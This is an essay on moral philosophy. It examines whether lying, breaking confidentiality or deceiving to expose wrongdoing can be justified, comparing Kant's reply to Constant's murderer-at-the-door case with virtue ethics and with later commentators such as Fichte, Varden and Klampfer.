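# Wrongful acts done to expose wrongdoing: Kantian ethics, virtue ethics and the inquiring murderer

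## What the question is, and the two theories that answer it

People who expose wrongdoing often do something that is ordinarily wrong in the process. They lie to get inside an organisation, copy papers they promised to keep secret, or break a law against disclosure. Moral philosophers ask whether a person may do such things to expose a wrong, and what doing them shows about her.

Two traditions in ethics address this question. Kantian ethics comes from Immanuel Kant (1724–1804), who held that the supreme principle of morality is a principle of reason that binds us whatever we want. Kantians judge an act by the principle behind it. Virtue ethicists begin instead with the character of a good person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) traces their tradition to Plato and Aristotle in the West and to Mencius and Confucius in the East. The tradition declined in the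 nineteenth century and revived in the late 1950s, a revival signaled by Elizabeth Anscombe's article "Modern Moral Philosophy".

Kantian ethics and virtue ethics both differ from consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results. A consequentialist can judge a lie that exposes a fraud fairly simply, by comparing the harm it does with the harm it prevents. Kantians and virtue ethicists also care about harm, but they do not think this comparison settles whether the lie is right, so they need a fuller explanation.

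### Three cases

A murderer comes to the door and asks where to find the householder's friend, who is hiding inside. This case is the best-known objection to Kant, who replied in 1797 that lying would be wrong even here.

An accountant signed a confidentiality agreement when she joined her firm. Through her work, she finds records of safety failures that the firm has concealed. She copies the records and gives them to a newspaper.

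A reporter suspects a company of breaking the law. He takes a job there under a false name and films the violations.

Only the accountant is a whistleblower in the usual sense. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, defines a whistleblower as someone who comes across wrongdoing in her organisation through her work and reports it in order to stop it. The reporter went looking for wrongdoing, and he belongs to the company only because he lied to get in. Boot also distinguishes between reports within the organisation, to a supervisory authority and to the public through the media, and finds that public disclosure, which the accountant has chosen, raises the most ethical questions.

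People often assume that whistleblowing needs a justification, which suggests that they think it is at least a pro tanto wrong, meaning that something counts against it but other reasons can outweigh that. Even if other reasons do outweigh it, perhaps the accountant is permitted to hand over the records but not obliged to, since employers demote and fire whistleblowers and states sometimes imprison them.

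Philosophers tend to discuss the householder far more than the accountant or the reporter, but a verdict on his case does not settle theirs. He wants to hide the truth, because an honest answer would lead the murderer to his victim. The accountant and the reporter want people to know the truth, and the doubt is about how they get it or pass it on. Someone could hold that the householder may lie but the reporter may not, or could forbid both lies and still not object to the accountant, who, as described, has told none.

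### Lying, deceiving and withholding

That last point depends on what counts as a lie. On the traditional definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out, to lie is to make a statement to another person that one believes is false, intending that person to believe it is true. The statement need not be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, guards interrogate a prisoner about where his comrade is. The prisoner believes the comrade is with his cousins but tells the guards he is in the cemetery. By chance the comrade is there, and the guards arrest him. By this definition the prisoner lied, although what he said was true and he deceived nobody about where his comrade was.

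Philosophers dispute whether the intention to deceive belongs in the definition of lying. A guilty witness might say "I did not do it" when everyone in court already knows that he did. He cannot expect anybody to believe him, but Roy Sorensen, who defines lying as just asserting what one does not believe, counts this as a lie. The dispute does not affect the three cases, because the householder who lies and the reporter both want to be believed. The rival definitions agree on the part that matters here, which is that a liar states something she believes false as if she believed it.

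To deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to believe something false, so a lie that nobody believes is still a lie but is not deception. Deception also does not require a false statement. Kant's example was packing a bag as though for a journey, in order to catch a thief. A true statement can also deceive. Suppose that John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week, and she truthfully replies that he has had mononucleosis for a fortnight. If she went out with him the night before and her reply is meant to make John believe that she has not seen him, she deceives John if he believes it.

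Withholding means keeping back what one knows without saying anything false. Someone who withholds does not lie, because a lie requires a statement, but it is less clear whether she deceives. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan counted preventing a person from acquiring a true belief as a form of deception. Others reply that ignorance differs from error, just as having no idea what the capital of Estonia is differs from thinking it is Riga. *Shedding Light on Keeping People in the Dark* gives an account of the more active kind of withholding. It holds that you keep someone in the dark about a fact when you intentionally cause her not to have a true belief about it, for example by locking a drawer.

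The householder, then, can refuse to answer, say something true but misleading, or lie. If he refuses, the murderer may infer all he needs to know. The reporter lies when he writes a false name on the application form, and he deceives without making a statement when he wears the company's overalls over a hidden camera. The accountant's position is odder because she was withholding information before she went to the newspaper, as she had promised to, and her silence helped keep the public uninformed. If she does wrong, it is by breaking her promise and taking what she had no permission to take.

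### How Kant tests an act

A maxim, in Kant's terms, is the principle a person acts on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* gives its form as "I will do A in circumstances C in order to bring about E". The accountant's maxim might be "I will copy confidential records when my employer conceals a danger, in order to warn the people exposed to it." An employee who copied the same records to sell them to a competitor would be acting on a different maxim, so a Kantian would have to judge him separately.

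Maxims must conform to the categorical imperative, Kant's supreme principle of morality, which is categorical because it does not depend on what anyone happens to want. Kant illustrates this with false promises. The advice "Do not promise falsely, or people will stop lending to you" applies only to someone who cares about credit, so a man who is leaving town for good can ignore it. If a false promise is wrong in itself, the command not to make one applies to him too.

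Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, states this one principle in several versions. The universal-law formula forbids acting on a maxim that one could not will everyone to act on. His example is a man who needs money and considers borrowing it on a promise to repay, knowing that he cannot. If everyone in need did the same, as if by a law of nature, nobody would believe such promises. But the man's plan works only if the lender believes him. He is therefore trying to conceive a world in which his promise gets him the money and no promise of that sort could get anyone anything. The objection is that his plan is inconsistent with everyone adopting it, whether or not the resulting world would be unpleasant.

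A comfortable man's decision never to help anybody fails in a different way. A world of people like him is conceivable, and Kant even thought the human race could get along in it. But the man cannot consistently will such a world, because at some point he will need help, and he would have willed away all hope of getting it.

Kant draws two sorts of duty from these two failures. A perfect duty, such as the duty not to make lying promises, requires or forbids a definite act and allows no exception just because one would like it. An imperfect duty sets an end, such as the happiness of others, and leaves room in how to pursue it, so I must help people sometimes and to some extent but may choose whom and how. Kant has a reputation for siding with secrecy because keeping one's word looks like a perfect duty, while warning strangers looks like a kind of help. But this doesn't settle whether the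 accountant must keep her promise. Kant's borrower never meant to keep his, while she may have signed in good faith, years before she knew there was anything to hide. The reporter who signs a contract in an invented name is much more like the borrower.

The humanity formula forbids using a person merely as a means, but it allows using people in ways to which they can consent. A passenger who pays the agreed fare does a taxi driver no wrong by using him to get across town, because he can consent to this use of his work. The lender in Kant's example cannot consent to what the borrower is doing to him, because the scheme depends on his not knowing about it. Kant also thought that even the most vicious people remain persons and deserve basic respect. A Kantian who wants to defend the householder's lie therefore has to explain how one can deceive the man at the door and still respect him, and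 it is not enough to point out that he is a murderer.

### Virtue and practical wisdom

A virtue is a settled excellence of character that shapes what a person notices, feels, chooses and does. On this view, a trader who always avoids cheating because he fears getting caught is not yet honest. For an honest person, the fact that a statement would be a lie is itself a strong reason not to make it, though perhaps not an overriding one. Because she is honest, she also prefers honest colleagues and is not amused by certain stories of successful trickery. Honesty is compatible with discretion, so she does not blurt out whatever is true.

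Aristotle held in *Nicomachean Ethics* that people acquire moral virtues by habit and become what they practise. A virtue ethicist might therefore worry about a reporter who spends his whole career under false names, even if she would approve of each investigation on its own.

Good dispositions are not enough, however. Bravery enables a criminal to do more harm than a timid man could, and a kind impulse can lead someone to tell a lie she should not tell. A good adult also has practical wisdom, the ability to judge well what a particular situation calls for, which a well-meaning child lacks. The child thinks it kind to hide a painful truth from someone who needs to hear it, while the wise adult sees that it is not. In the accountant's case, practical wisdom would include knowing whether the records prove what they seem to prove, whether a regulator would act on them, and who besides the guilty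 would suffer from their publication.

### The act, the credit and the character

Public argument about people who reveal secrets usually starts with a judgment of the person. Boot notes that the public whistleblower is either reviled as a traitor or praised as a hero. Both labels combine three separate questions: whether the act was right, whether she deserves credit for it, and whether she has a good character.

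Kant's example of the honest merchant shows that whether an act is right is a separate question from whether the person deserves credit for it. The merchant acts rightly in charging everyone the same price, even a child. But he does it because a reputation for fairness is good for trade, so for Kant his act has no moral worth, which is the credit an act earns when a person does it because it is right. Likewise, if the accountant may give the records to the newspaper, she may do so even out of spite towards a manager who passed her over for promotion. The public gets the same warning whatever her motive, though she earns no credit for giving it out of spite.

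Kant sets aside acts contrary to duty before he raises the question of moral worth, because nobody can do from duty what duty forbids. So if the householder's lie is wrong, as Kant maintained, it cannot have moral worth, though the householder's love for his friend may make us think gently of him.

Whether someone has a good character is a separate question from whether her act was right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on virtue ethics calls it reckless to ascribe a virtue to someone based on a single act, or even a run of similar acts, especially without knowing her reasons. The accountant might be brave about this one thing and a coward about everything else. People without virtue sometimes do the right thing, and a virtuous person can occasionally do the wrong thing and still be virtuous. If a newspaper reader learns that a source also cheated on her expenses, that tells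 him something about her but doesn't help him judge whether she ought to have copied the files.

Kantians and virtue ethicists both answer the question about acts and the question about character, although textbook contrasts sometimes suggest that Kantians answer only the first and virtue ethicists only the second.

Kant wrote at length about character. In the *Groundwork* he describes a man who is cold by temperament to the sufferings of others but helps them because it is his duty, and says that the worth of character begins here. In later work he defined virtue as the moral strength of a person's will in fulfilling her duty, and he counted honesty, beneficence and gratitude among the virtues. He differs from Aristotle partly in his psychology and partly in his order of explanation. Aristotle would have thought it better not to be tempted than to have the strength to resist. Kant also works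 out what duty requires first, and then describes the good person as someone firmly committed to it. To find out whether the accountant may break her promise, he could not ask what an honest woman would do, because he would need the answer before he could say what honesty demanded of her.

Virtue ethicists can argue in that direction, and they do judge acts as right or wrong. On Rosalind Hursthouse's account, a right act is what a virtuous person would characteristically do in the circumstances. Critics used to object that this gives too little guidance, since a student choosing between music and engineering would have to wonder what Socrates would have studied. Virtue ethicists reply, drawing on a hint of Anscombe's, that the words for virtues and vices already supply rules, such as "do what is honest" and "do not do what is uncharitable", and that the list of vices is long and specific.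 For the accountant, handing over the records might be disloyal or indiscreet, but leaving them in the drawer might be irresponsible or feeble. She needs practical wisdom to tell which of these words fits. A Kantian has to do the same work, since Kant thought that applying moral laws takes judgment sharpened by experience.

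## Constant's murderer and Kant's reply of 1797

The householder's case, which English-speaking philosophers usually call "the murderer at the door", was already old in 1797, though many readers assume that Kant made it up. He wrote about it only because the French politician Benjamin Constant had used it against him.

### From Firmus to Cramer

Augustine told a version in *De mendacio*, the earlier of his two treatises on lying. Firmus, the bishop of Thagaste in North Africa, was hiding a man the emperor wanted. When messengers came for the man, Firmus told them that he could neither lie nor betray him, and he held to this under torture. Augustine approved, but he saw that although Firmus could refuse to say where the man was, refusing to say whether he was in the house would suggest that he was there. Augustine advised replying that one knows where the man is but will never point him out,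 because this answer doesn't indicate any particular place.

The *Introduction* to Timmermann's *Kant and the Supposed Right to Lie* (2025) follows the case from there into the eighteenth century, when most writers allowed the lie. Samuel Johnson said that you may mislead a murderer about which way a man has gone, because you already have an obligation not to betray the man. Johann David Michaelis, a theologian at Göttingen, was stricter. According to Timmermann's *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'* (2025), he advised telling the truth, because the murderer would think it a lie. Kant's own followers disagreed. One, writing anonymously before Kant joined the debate, held that a person must deny that the fugitive is in the room.

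In his 1796 pamphlet *Des réactions politiques*, Benjamin Constant complained that a "German philosopher" called it a crime to lie to a murderer who asks whether our friend, whom he is pursuing, has taken refuge in our house. Karl Friedrich Cramer translated the pamphlet the following year. In *On a supposed right to lie from philanthropy*, his introduction to Kant's reply, Allen Wood (2012) reports that Cramer added a note saying Constant had told him the philosopher was Kant. Kant accepted the charge and said that he had defended the view in print before, although Timmermann holds that he had not.

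Neither Constant nor Kant mentions a door. In other versions from the period, the two men meet in the street, or the pursuer bursts into the room with his sword drawn. In a children's book of 1792, the pursuer is a captain hunting a servant whom he wrongly suspects of stealing his dog. These differences matter because some modern defenders of the lie imagine a murderer who hides his purpose, and argue that the householder may deceive someone who is trying to deceive him. The traditional pursuer deceives nobody, and it would be strange to allow lying to a murderer only if he hides his purpose.

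More importantly, Kant adds to the case that the householder "cannot avoid answering Yes or No" and that someone is unjustly forcing him to speak. Timmermann takes the force to be a threat to kill the householder too. So the householder can neither stay silent nor use Augustine's clever reply.

Kant therefore answers a much narrower question than the one people usually discuss. He does not require anyone to volunteer a friend's hiding place, though Thomas De Quincey joked that he had made this every good man's duty. Nor does he say that the householder must do nothing after answering. Kant imagines neighbours seizing the murderer while he searches the house, and the householder could surely shout for them. People who expose wrongdoing are seldom forced to answer in this way. The accountant could copy records for months before anyone asked her about them directly.

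### Constant's argument

Constant thought that an unconditional duty to tell the truth would make society impossible, but he wanted to keep the principle. He wrote that when a true principle seems impossible to apply, we are missing a "middle principle" that connects it to the circumstances. His example was the principle that laws bind only those who helped to make them. A very small society can apply this directly, but a large one needs the middle principle that people can take part through representatives.

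For truthfulness, he proposed to look at who has a right to the truth. With one unstated step filled in, his argument runs as follows:

1. Every duty that one person has corresponds to a right that another person has.
2. So I have a duty to tell someone the truth only if he has a right to it.
3. Nobody has a right to a truth that injures others.
4. The truth about where the friend is would injure the friend.
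5. So the murderer has no right to this truth, and the householder has no duty to tell him.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but two of them are doubtful as stated. The first leaves no room for imperfect duties such as helping others, since no particular stranger has a right to my help. The third is too broad, because a witness's honest testimony injures a guilty defendant, and the accountant's records would injure the managers who hid the safety failures. Constant presumably meant truths that lead to wrongful injury. Without that qualification, any wrongdoer could argue that a court has no right to the truth about him.

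Constant's conclusion also does not establish that the householder may lie. "No duty to tell him the truth" could mean that the householder need not inform the murderer, or that he may say something false to him. If a stranger on a train asks what I earn, he has no right to know and I may decline to say, but it does not follow that I may name a false figure. Constant's argument works only if the duty not to speak falsely lapses along with the duty to inform, and Kant denies that it does.

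However, Kant's stipulation that the man must answer yes or no helps Constant's case, because the man then cannot keep the information to himself without lying. Constant could reasonably object that a right to keep something from a murderer is of little use if it disappears as soon as the murderer insists on an answer.

### Kant's reply

Kant begins his essay, titled *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* in one older translation, by objecting that the phrase "a right to the truth" is meaningless. I can own a coat and decide who may wear it, but whether my friend is in the house does not depend on anybody's will. Truthfulness, which means saying what I believe, does depend on me. A householder who says "yes" after his friend has slipped out unnoticed has been truthful, although what he said is false.

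This is a weak objection to Constant, who clearly meant a right to be told the truth. Kant's more serious disagreement is with the claim that duties correspond to the hearer's rights. He agrees with Constant that the murderer has no complaint, and says that by lying I do "no wrong to him who unjustly compels me to speak". But he thinks that we owe truthfulness to everyone, regardless of who is asking. Saying that the murderer has forfeited his claims therefore does not answer Kant, who never relied on them.

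Kant bases his argument on contracts instead. People acquire rights under a contract by taking each other at their word. A liar does what he can to make everyone stop believing declarations, and every right founded on contract would then lose its force. A lie therefore wrongs mankind even when it injures no individual. Kant adds that even the smallest exception to the duty to tell the truth would make the laws of contract uncertain and useless.

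The claim about contracts is true enough, but the claim about the liar is false if Kant means it as a prediction. The householder's neighbours would not refuse to sign a lease with him because he once misled a murderer, and some would trust him more. Kant's wording, "so far as in me lies", suggests that he is objecting to the principle on which the liar acts rather than predicting the lie's effects. If so, the objection depends on what that principle is, and a man who lies only to people who force an answer out of him in order to kill has not adopted a principle about contracts.

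Contract law already survives a similar exception. Adam Smith discussed a traveller who promises money to a highwayman to save his life, and thought it absurd that a judge should make him pay. Refusing to enforce that promise does not weaken other contracts, such as mortgages. Smith still thought a gentleman would feel some obligation to keep even this promise, if the sum were not ruinous. So one can take a person's word very seriously without believing that any exception would destroy the practice of promising.

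Kant answers arguments of this kind by saying that principles are principles only because they are universal, and that exceptions destroy their universality. On his view, Constant's middle principles may spell out how a rule applies to actual cases, but may never exempt anyone from it. He adds that a man who is asked whether he intends to speak the truth, and first wants to consider possible exceptions, is already potentially a liar. That is fair to say of someone about to sign a contract. But "do not lie, except to someone who extorts an answer in order to kill" is also universal, in that it applies to everyone alike. The universal-law formula would test whether we could will everyone to act on this rule, but Kant does not apply that formula in the essay.

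A better version of the argument comes from Kant's political philosophy. Nisenbaum (2025), in *Getting at the Root of Evil*, sets it out with help from the Kant scholar Jacob Weinrib. For Kant, public rights come from the united will of the people, and people cannot form a united will if each is entitled to say one thing and mean another. On this version the damage comes from the entitlement to lie, so it does not matter that a single lie has no visible effect on trust. Nisenbaum still finds the argument incomplete because Kant does not take into account that the murderer has already set himself against the united will by attacking someone else's freedom.

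Kant calls the householder's lie a formal wrong, one that violates the principle of right without violating any individual's rights. He also uses this category in his *Doctrine of Right*, a parallel Helga Varden points out in *On a supposed right to lie from philanthropy*, her *Kant Lexicon* entry on the essay. There Kant considers people who choose to go on living without any law. When they feud, they do one another no wrong, but they do wrong in the highest degree because they have refused the only condition in which anyone's rights could be secure. The parallel makes the idea of a formal wrong easier to accept. It is less clear that the householder commits one, since he has not refused to live under law and is protecting his friend from a man who has.

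Kant also holds the liar responsible for whatever harm follows from the lie, which is a separate claim and needs its own defence.

### Kant's three grounds against lying

The contract argument is one of three that Kant used at different times, and not all of them lead to absolutism, the view that no lie is ever permissible.

In his lectures of the 1770s, Kant said that a lie breaks a tacit agreement people have made so that they can exchange information. Timmermann (2025), in *Kant's Duties of Truthfulness*, explains that early modern writers distinguished the *mendacium*, a morally objectionable lie, from the *falsiloquium*, a morally innocent false statement. Kant accepted this distinction in the lectures and allowed untruthful statements in certain extreme cases. A view based on agreement can allow such exceptions because agreements have limits. This one need not cover what you say to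 a man with a sword at your throat, since the two of you are not exchanging information.

By the time of the *Doctrine of Virtue*, the part of the *Metaphysics of Morals* that deals with ethics, Kant had rejected the distinction. There he treats lying as a violation of a duty to oneself. The liar degrades himself by saying what he does not think, whether or not anyone suffers. Kant remarks that the Bible dates the first crime from a lie, not from Cain's murder of his brother. He also rejects any proof that starts from the harm lies do to others, because it would establish a duty of benevolence rather than one of truthfulness. This ground allows no exceptions, because if the wrongness of a lie does not depend on the harm it does, preventing harm cannot easily justify it.

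The legal argument of 1797, as Kant states it, allows no exceptions either. It fits awkwardly with his *Doctrine of Right*, published the same year. There he says people are authorised to tell others things "true and sincere or untrue and insincere", since it is up to the listeners whether to believe them. He treats a lie as a legal wrong to someone only if it takes away what belongs to that person, as fraud and slander do.

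Anyone who quotes Kant against a person who lied to expose a wrong should therefore say which argument they mean. The contract argument is weak against the householder, who is not making a contract, but much stronger against the reporter, who signs an employment contract in a false name.

### Error, exaggeration or law

Many of Kant's admirers have tried to separate him from the essay. H. J. Paton argued in 1954 that Kant wrote it "in a bad temper in his old age". Kant was 73, and on Paton's account he forgot that he had never taught the doctrine, took offence at Constant and fell back on the strict beliefs of his upbringing. Paton thought the milder lectures were closer to Kant's real view. But the lectures are some twenty years older than the essay, and Kant was just as severe in the *Doctrine of Virtue*, where he was not answering a critic. Even if Paton is right that Kant's temper led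 him to publish the argument, that has no bearing on whether the argument is sound.

Allen Wood suggested in a 2008 book that Kant's statements against lying are "rhetorical exaggerations" by a moralist who wanted to have the proper effect on his audience. Timmermann replies that this would make Kant a liar about lying. In a 1796 essay, Kant had counted it as a lie to present something as certain when one knows that one is not certain of it. Timmermann's reply does not refute Wood, because moralists do sometimes break their own rules. A stronger objection is that Wood's suggestion requires evidence that Kant privately believed something milder in the 1790s, and the early lectures are too old to provide it.

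Varden (2010), in *Kant and Lying to the Murderer at the Door*, reads the essay literally, but as a claim about law. In a footnote Kant sets aside the duty to oneself and says he is concerned only with a duty of right. On Varden's reading, he is asking how the courts of a just state should treat a private person caught between a murderer and his victim. She thinks he wants to protect the householder's freedom to stay out of it. A man cannot gain a legal right to have me lie for him by running into my house, and no court may punish me for answering truthfully.

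Critics often replace the murderer with a Nazi officer looking for Jews in people's homes. This case seems especially hard for Varden, because she holds that citizens may not lie to public officials, who represent everyone. She answers that the officer did not represent a public authority. The Nazi regime denied some of its people their most basic rights, including rights over their own bodies, so it was what Kant called barbarism, or power without freedom and law, and nobody had a duty to tell its officers the truth. On Varden's account, an official of a legitimate state who lies to the public about what her office has done also commits a formal wrong, because she is supposed to act for everyone and has put her private judgment in place of theirs.

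Varden's reading explains why Kant talks so much about courts and contracts, but it does not make him less strict about lying to ordinary murderers. Timmermann points out that whatever Kant's doctrine of right forbids is also morally impermissible, and Kant condemned lying just as firmly in ethics. Varden agrees about the ethics. In her *Lexicon* entry she says that even the lies people told to Nazi soldiers were formal wrongs, and that this is why those who tell such lies experience them as regrettable. A woman who lied to save the family in her attic may well have regretted that she had to, but it is hard to believe that she was troubled by the damage to the conditions of right in general.

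Richard McCarty uses Kant's theory of right to reach the opposite verdict. He calls the murderer's question a trap question because a person cannot evade it without giving away the true answer. For Kant, a right includes the authority to coerce anyone who hinders it, up to the point where both people are equally free again. The householder is free to keep his friend's whereabouts to himself, and the murderer is trying to take that freedom away. McCarty concludes that the householder may lie, since a false answer is an effective way to keep that freedom. On his account, a thief still may not lie when the owner asks whether he took her necklace, since he was never free to conceal the theft, and nobody may lie more than necessary.

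This argument shows at most that the lie does not wrong the murderer, which Kant had already granted. It does not answer the charge that the lie wrongs humanity, so McCarty's conclusion holds only if the contract argument fails, as it seems to. His view also permits more than some readers will like. In one of his examples, a detective investigating a man's death discovers that the man had been having an affair, which had no bearing on the death. The widow asks the detective directly whether her husband was unfaithful, and McCarty thinks he may answer that nothing like that turned up. The widow has threatened nobody, so it is much less obvious that the detective may lie to her than that the householder may lie to a murderer.

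Other scholars see no point in defending Kant's position. Mertens (2016), in *On Kant's Duty to Speak the Truth*, says that it "cannot be salvaged" but is worth studying for what it reveals about his philosophy of law. Kant regarded truthfulness as a necessary condition of any state governed by law. He did not give even the right to life that status, as his defence of the death penalty against the Italian reformer Cesare Beccaria shows. This helps explain how he could care more about whether the householder tells the truth than about the friend's life, though it does not justify him.

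Timmermann thinks that Kant meant what he wrote and that the contract argument is "woefully inadequate". He adds that the argument was not Kant's own, since Michaelis had published it in 1750 and Kant revived it to have a reply to Constant. Sánchez Polo (2026) reviews Timmermann's book in *Between formal wrongs and fatal truths*. She finds Kant's position harder to dismiss after reading the book, but thinks it leaves open whether he succeeds. The two verdicts are compatible, because the contract argument can fail while the duty to oneself still holds. Timmermann writes little about that duty in his book.

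### The case for never lying

The best defence of Kant's strictness starts from his view of self-deception. He thought that people rarely reject morality openly, and instead do what suits them and then find a respectable principle to cover it. Someone who allows herself to lie for a good enough reason has to judge whether her reason is good enough, and she is badly placed to do so. The householder believes that he is lying for his friend's sake, but he may simply be afraid. And a person who cannot be honest with herself about her reasons cannot govern herself by reasons at all. That would make truthfulness a more fundamental duty than most others, and would explain why Kant was stricter about it.

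The weak point in this defence is the step from lying to oneself to lying to someone else. The householder can tell the murderer that nobody is there while knowing exactly what he is doing and why. If he is also frightened, that affects how much credit he deserves, as concern for reputation did for the merchant, but it does not make the lie wrong. Self-deception is a greater worry when people have time to talk themselves into things. An employee with a grudge may spend months persuading herself that the public needs to see her manager's emails. She has good reason to distrust her excuses and ask someone else's opinion, but that does not mean no excuse is ever good.

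Johann Gottlieb Fichte, a younger philosopher in Kant's tradition, also concluded that we may not lie to the murderer. His argument, in the *System of Ethics* of 1798, was independent of Kant's essay and rested on different grounds. As Nisenbaum reconstructs his view, each of us has a duty to promote every rational being's freedom. To be free in Fichte's sense, a person must think about what she is doing, choose an end and achieve it. False information interferes with this, because someone who acts on it produces something other than what she intended. So I may not lie to anyone, including my enemies, since I must never give up hope that they will improve.

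Fichte then asks why the householder should answer the question at all. He can tell the pursuer that he owes him no answer, that the man seems to intend something evil and should give it up of his own free will, and that otherwise he will defend the victim at the risk of his own life. Fichte says that philosophers who see no alternative to lying are really afraid for themselves. The pursuer may turn on the householder, but he may also be so startled by this resistance that he calms down and is willing to negotiate. Nisenbaum imagines that the pursuer is chasing a debtor who broke a promise to repay him. Someone who treats the pursuer as capable of thinking might convince him that killing the debtor will not recover the money, and that he could offer a repayment plan.

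Fichte asks much more of the householder than Kant does. Timmermann (2025), in *The Intricacies of Constant's Example*, calls Fichte "by far the more radical moralist of the two". Fichte also avoids the worst feature of Kant's position, since his householder never hands over the information as if the rest were none of his business. But he does so by dropping the stipulation that the householder must say yes or no. If refusing to answer reveals that the friend is inside and the pursuer is not startled, the friend's life depends on how well the householder can fight.

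Nisenbaum admits that Fichte's advice can seem hopelessly naive if the pursuer is a Nazi officer, and that Fichte's confidence rested partly on a belief in providence. Her own defence does not rely on providence. Fichte traced evil to a failure to reflect. Hannah Arendt came to a similar conclusion after watching the trial of Adolf Eichmann, one of the main organisers of the Holocaust, who struck her as unable to think. If they are right, a lie only blocks the evildoer for the moment, while urging him to reflect addresses the cause. Nisenbaum accepts that such appeals will often fail.

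Even if Fichte and Arendt are right about the cause, the friend needs protection immediately, and the murderer's moral education may take years. The householder could lie now and reason with him later, when nobody's life depends on the outcome. Fichte would object that the lie manages the man instead of persuading him. That is a real drawback, but the householder can accept it for an hour without giving up on persuading him later.

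Fichte's reasons for truthfulness, unlike Kant's, also count against silence. He held that we must correct other people's errors when they are about to act on them, and must tell them whatever we know that bears on what they are doing. The customers of the accountant's firm keep using its products, believing them to be safe. Her silence, like a lie, leaves them to act on a false belief, so by Fichte's reasoning she ought to tell them unless her promise to the firm changes this.

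## Who answers for the harm that a truth or a lie leads to

Kant holds a liar responsible even for harm nobody could have foreseen, but does not hold a person who tells the truth responsible for any harm that follows. This matters to people who expose wrongdoing, because they often hurt bystanders as well as the guilty.

### The friend who slipped out and the servant who lied

In *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives*, Kant supposes that the friend has left the house without the householder noticing. If the householder says "yes, he is here", the murderer goes in to search and the friend gets away. If the householder says "no", the murderer may walk off, meet the friend outside and kill him. Kant thinks we could justly accuse the householder of causing the death, and that a civil court could make him pay for it, however kind his intentions. But he thinks no court could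 find fault with the householder if he had said "yes" and the murderer had found the friend inside.

Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, discusses this example alongside another of Kant's, from the *Doctrine of Virtue*. A servant, following orders, tells a visitor that his master is not at home. Meanwhile the master sneaks off and commits a crime that the watchman sent to arrest him would otherwise have prevented. The servant's lie is far more ordinary than the householder's, and he may not know that a crime is coming, but Kant still says that he is partly to blame and that his own conscience will charge him with the result.

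Timmermann (2025) explains in *Luck and the Imputation of Harm* that, for Kant, a lie that does no harm is not punishable as such, but the liar becomes legally accountable if his lie happens to help the murderer. So if two householders tell the same lie, one may go free because his friend stayed in the cupboard, while the other may face a court because his friend had climbed out of the window and the lie led the murderer to him.

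### Duty absolves, wrongness implicates

In *Should We Consult Kant When Assessing Agent's Moral Responsibility for Harm?*, Klampfer divides Kant's claim into two principles. "Duty absolves" means that people are not responsible for the bad consequences of doing their duty. "Wrongness implicates" means that anyone who violates a duty is responsible for all the bad consequences of doing so. One could accept either principle without the other. For example, one could hold that the householder who tells the truth is not responsible for the murder, and still think it unfair to blame a householder who lies if the murderer then happens to meet the victim in the street.

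Kant takes the same position in his *Lectures on Ethics* as in his essay. In a passage Klampfer quotes, Kant says that if we do exactly what duty requires, the consequences count neither to our credit nor against us. They count only if we do less or more than duty requires.

Both halves of Kant's view have some appeal. An honest witness who helps convict a thief does not owe the thief's children their parent's lost wages. A burglar who accidentally starts a fire by knocking over a candle should pay for the damage. But Klampfer raises three objections to applying the two halves as widely as Kant does.

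His first argument concerns control. We usually hold people more responsible for what they can control, and people have little control over what they cannot foresee. A householder who tells the murderer the truth has every reason to expect his friend's death, while one who lies has no reason to expect it, yet Kant blames only the liar if the friend is killed.

Klampfer also thinks that responsibility should reflect how much a person contributed to the harm. The more other people's free choices come between a person's act and the harm, the less that person usually answers for it. The murderer's choice to kill comes between what the householder says and the death, whether the householder lies or tells the truth, so it cannot explain why only the liar should answer for the death.

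The last objection is about what we owe innocent victims. Suppose the friend survives the attack, badly wounded, and asks the truthful householder for an apology. On Kant's view, the householder owes him none, and the friend should take his complaint to the murderer. Klampfer finds this unsettling, since the householder knowingly gave the murderer the information he needed. Kant could have ranked doing right above preventing harm and still allowed that we may owe something to the people our right actions hurt.

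Klampfer grants for the sake of argument that the householder had a duty to tell the truth. If he also had a duty to help his friend, he violates a duty whatever he says. He would then be responsible for the death under "wrongness implicates" but not under "duty absolves". Kant avoids this contradiction only by denying that duties can really conflict.

### Defences of the doctrine

Kant himself argues that the truthful householder harms his friend only by accident, because he has to speak and truthfulness is an unconditional duty, so he is not free to choose. Klampfer replies that having no permissible alternative is different from having no alternative. The householder can lie, and Kant must think so too, or he could not blame him for lying.

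Kant also distinguishes harming someone from wronging him. He says the truthful householder does not wrong his friend, because nobody has a right to demand that others lie for his benefit. That may be so, but Klampfer points out that the friend could appeal to other rights, such as a right to help in defending himself. An act can also be right overall and still infringe someone's right.

Perhaps Kant meant only legal liability, since he writes about courts. The law gives him some support, because someone who sued over a harm traditionally had to show that the defendant was at fault and had caused it, so a defendant who only did his duty would win. But the law of complicity does not treat the liar as Kant does. On the account Klampfer uses, an accomplice must share the criminal's purpose, not just know about it. The truthful householder knows the murderer's purpose but does not share it, so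 he is not an accomplice. Neither is the liar, who was trying to prevent the murder.

A further defence appeals to moral luck, the problem that our judgment of a person seems to depend on things outside her control. Kant wanted to keep luck out of moral worth, and wrote that a good will that achieved nothing would still shine like a jewel. He may have wanted to protect the truthful householder from luck too.

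Klampfer replies that the results of lying depend on luck as much as the results of telling the truth, so luck should excuse both men or neither. He then argues that if luck excuses anyone, it excuses the liar. He uses an account on which an event is lucky if it happens but would not have happened in most similar situations. A friend who trusts the householder will usually stay hidden. If he does, telling the truth gets him killed, and his death is not a matter of bad luck. Lying would get him killed only through bad luck.

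That argument works against someone who defends Kant by citing luck, but not against someone who says that a liar, like the burglar with the candle, has chosen to act at his own risk. To answer the second view, we need to know why lying should carry such a risk when telling the truth does not.

### Why a liar might take on more responsibility

Korsgaard explains this by Kant's idea that every person is a "first cause", someone who can start a chain of events by her own decision. If I tell you the facts and let you decide what to do, my responsibility ends there and yours begins. If I lie to you, I try to produce the decision I want by working your reason like a machine. Because I have taken control of the outcome from you, I am responsible for it, whether good or bad, at least in my own conscience.

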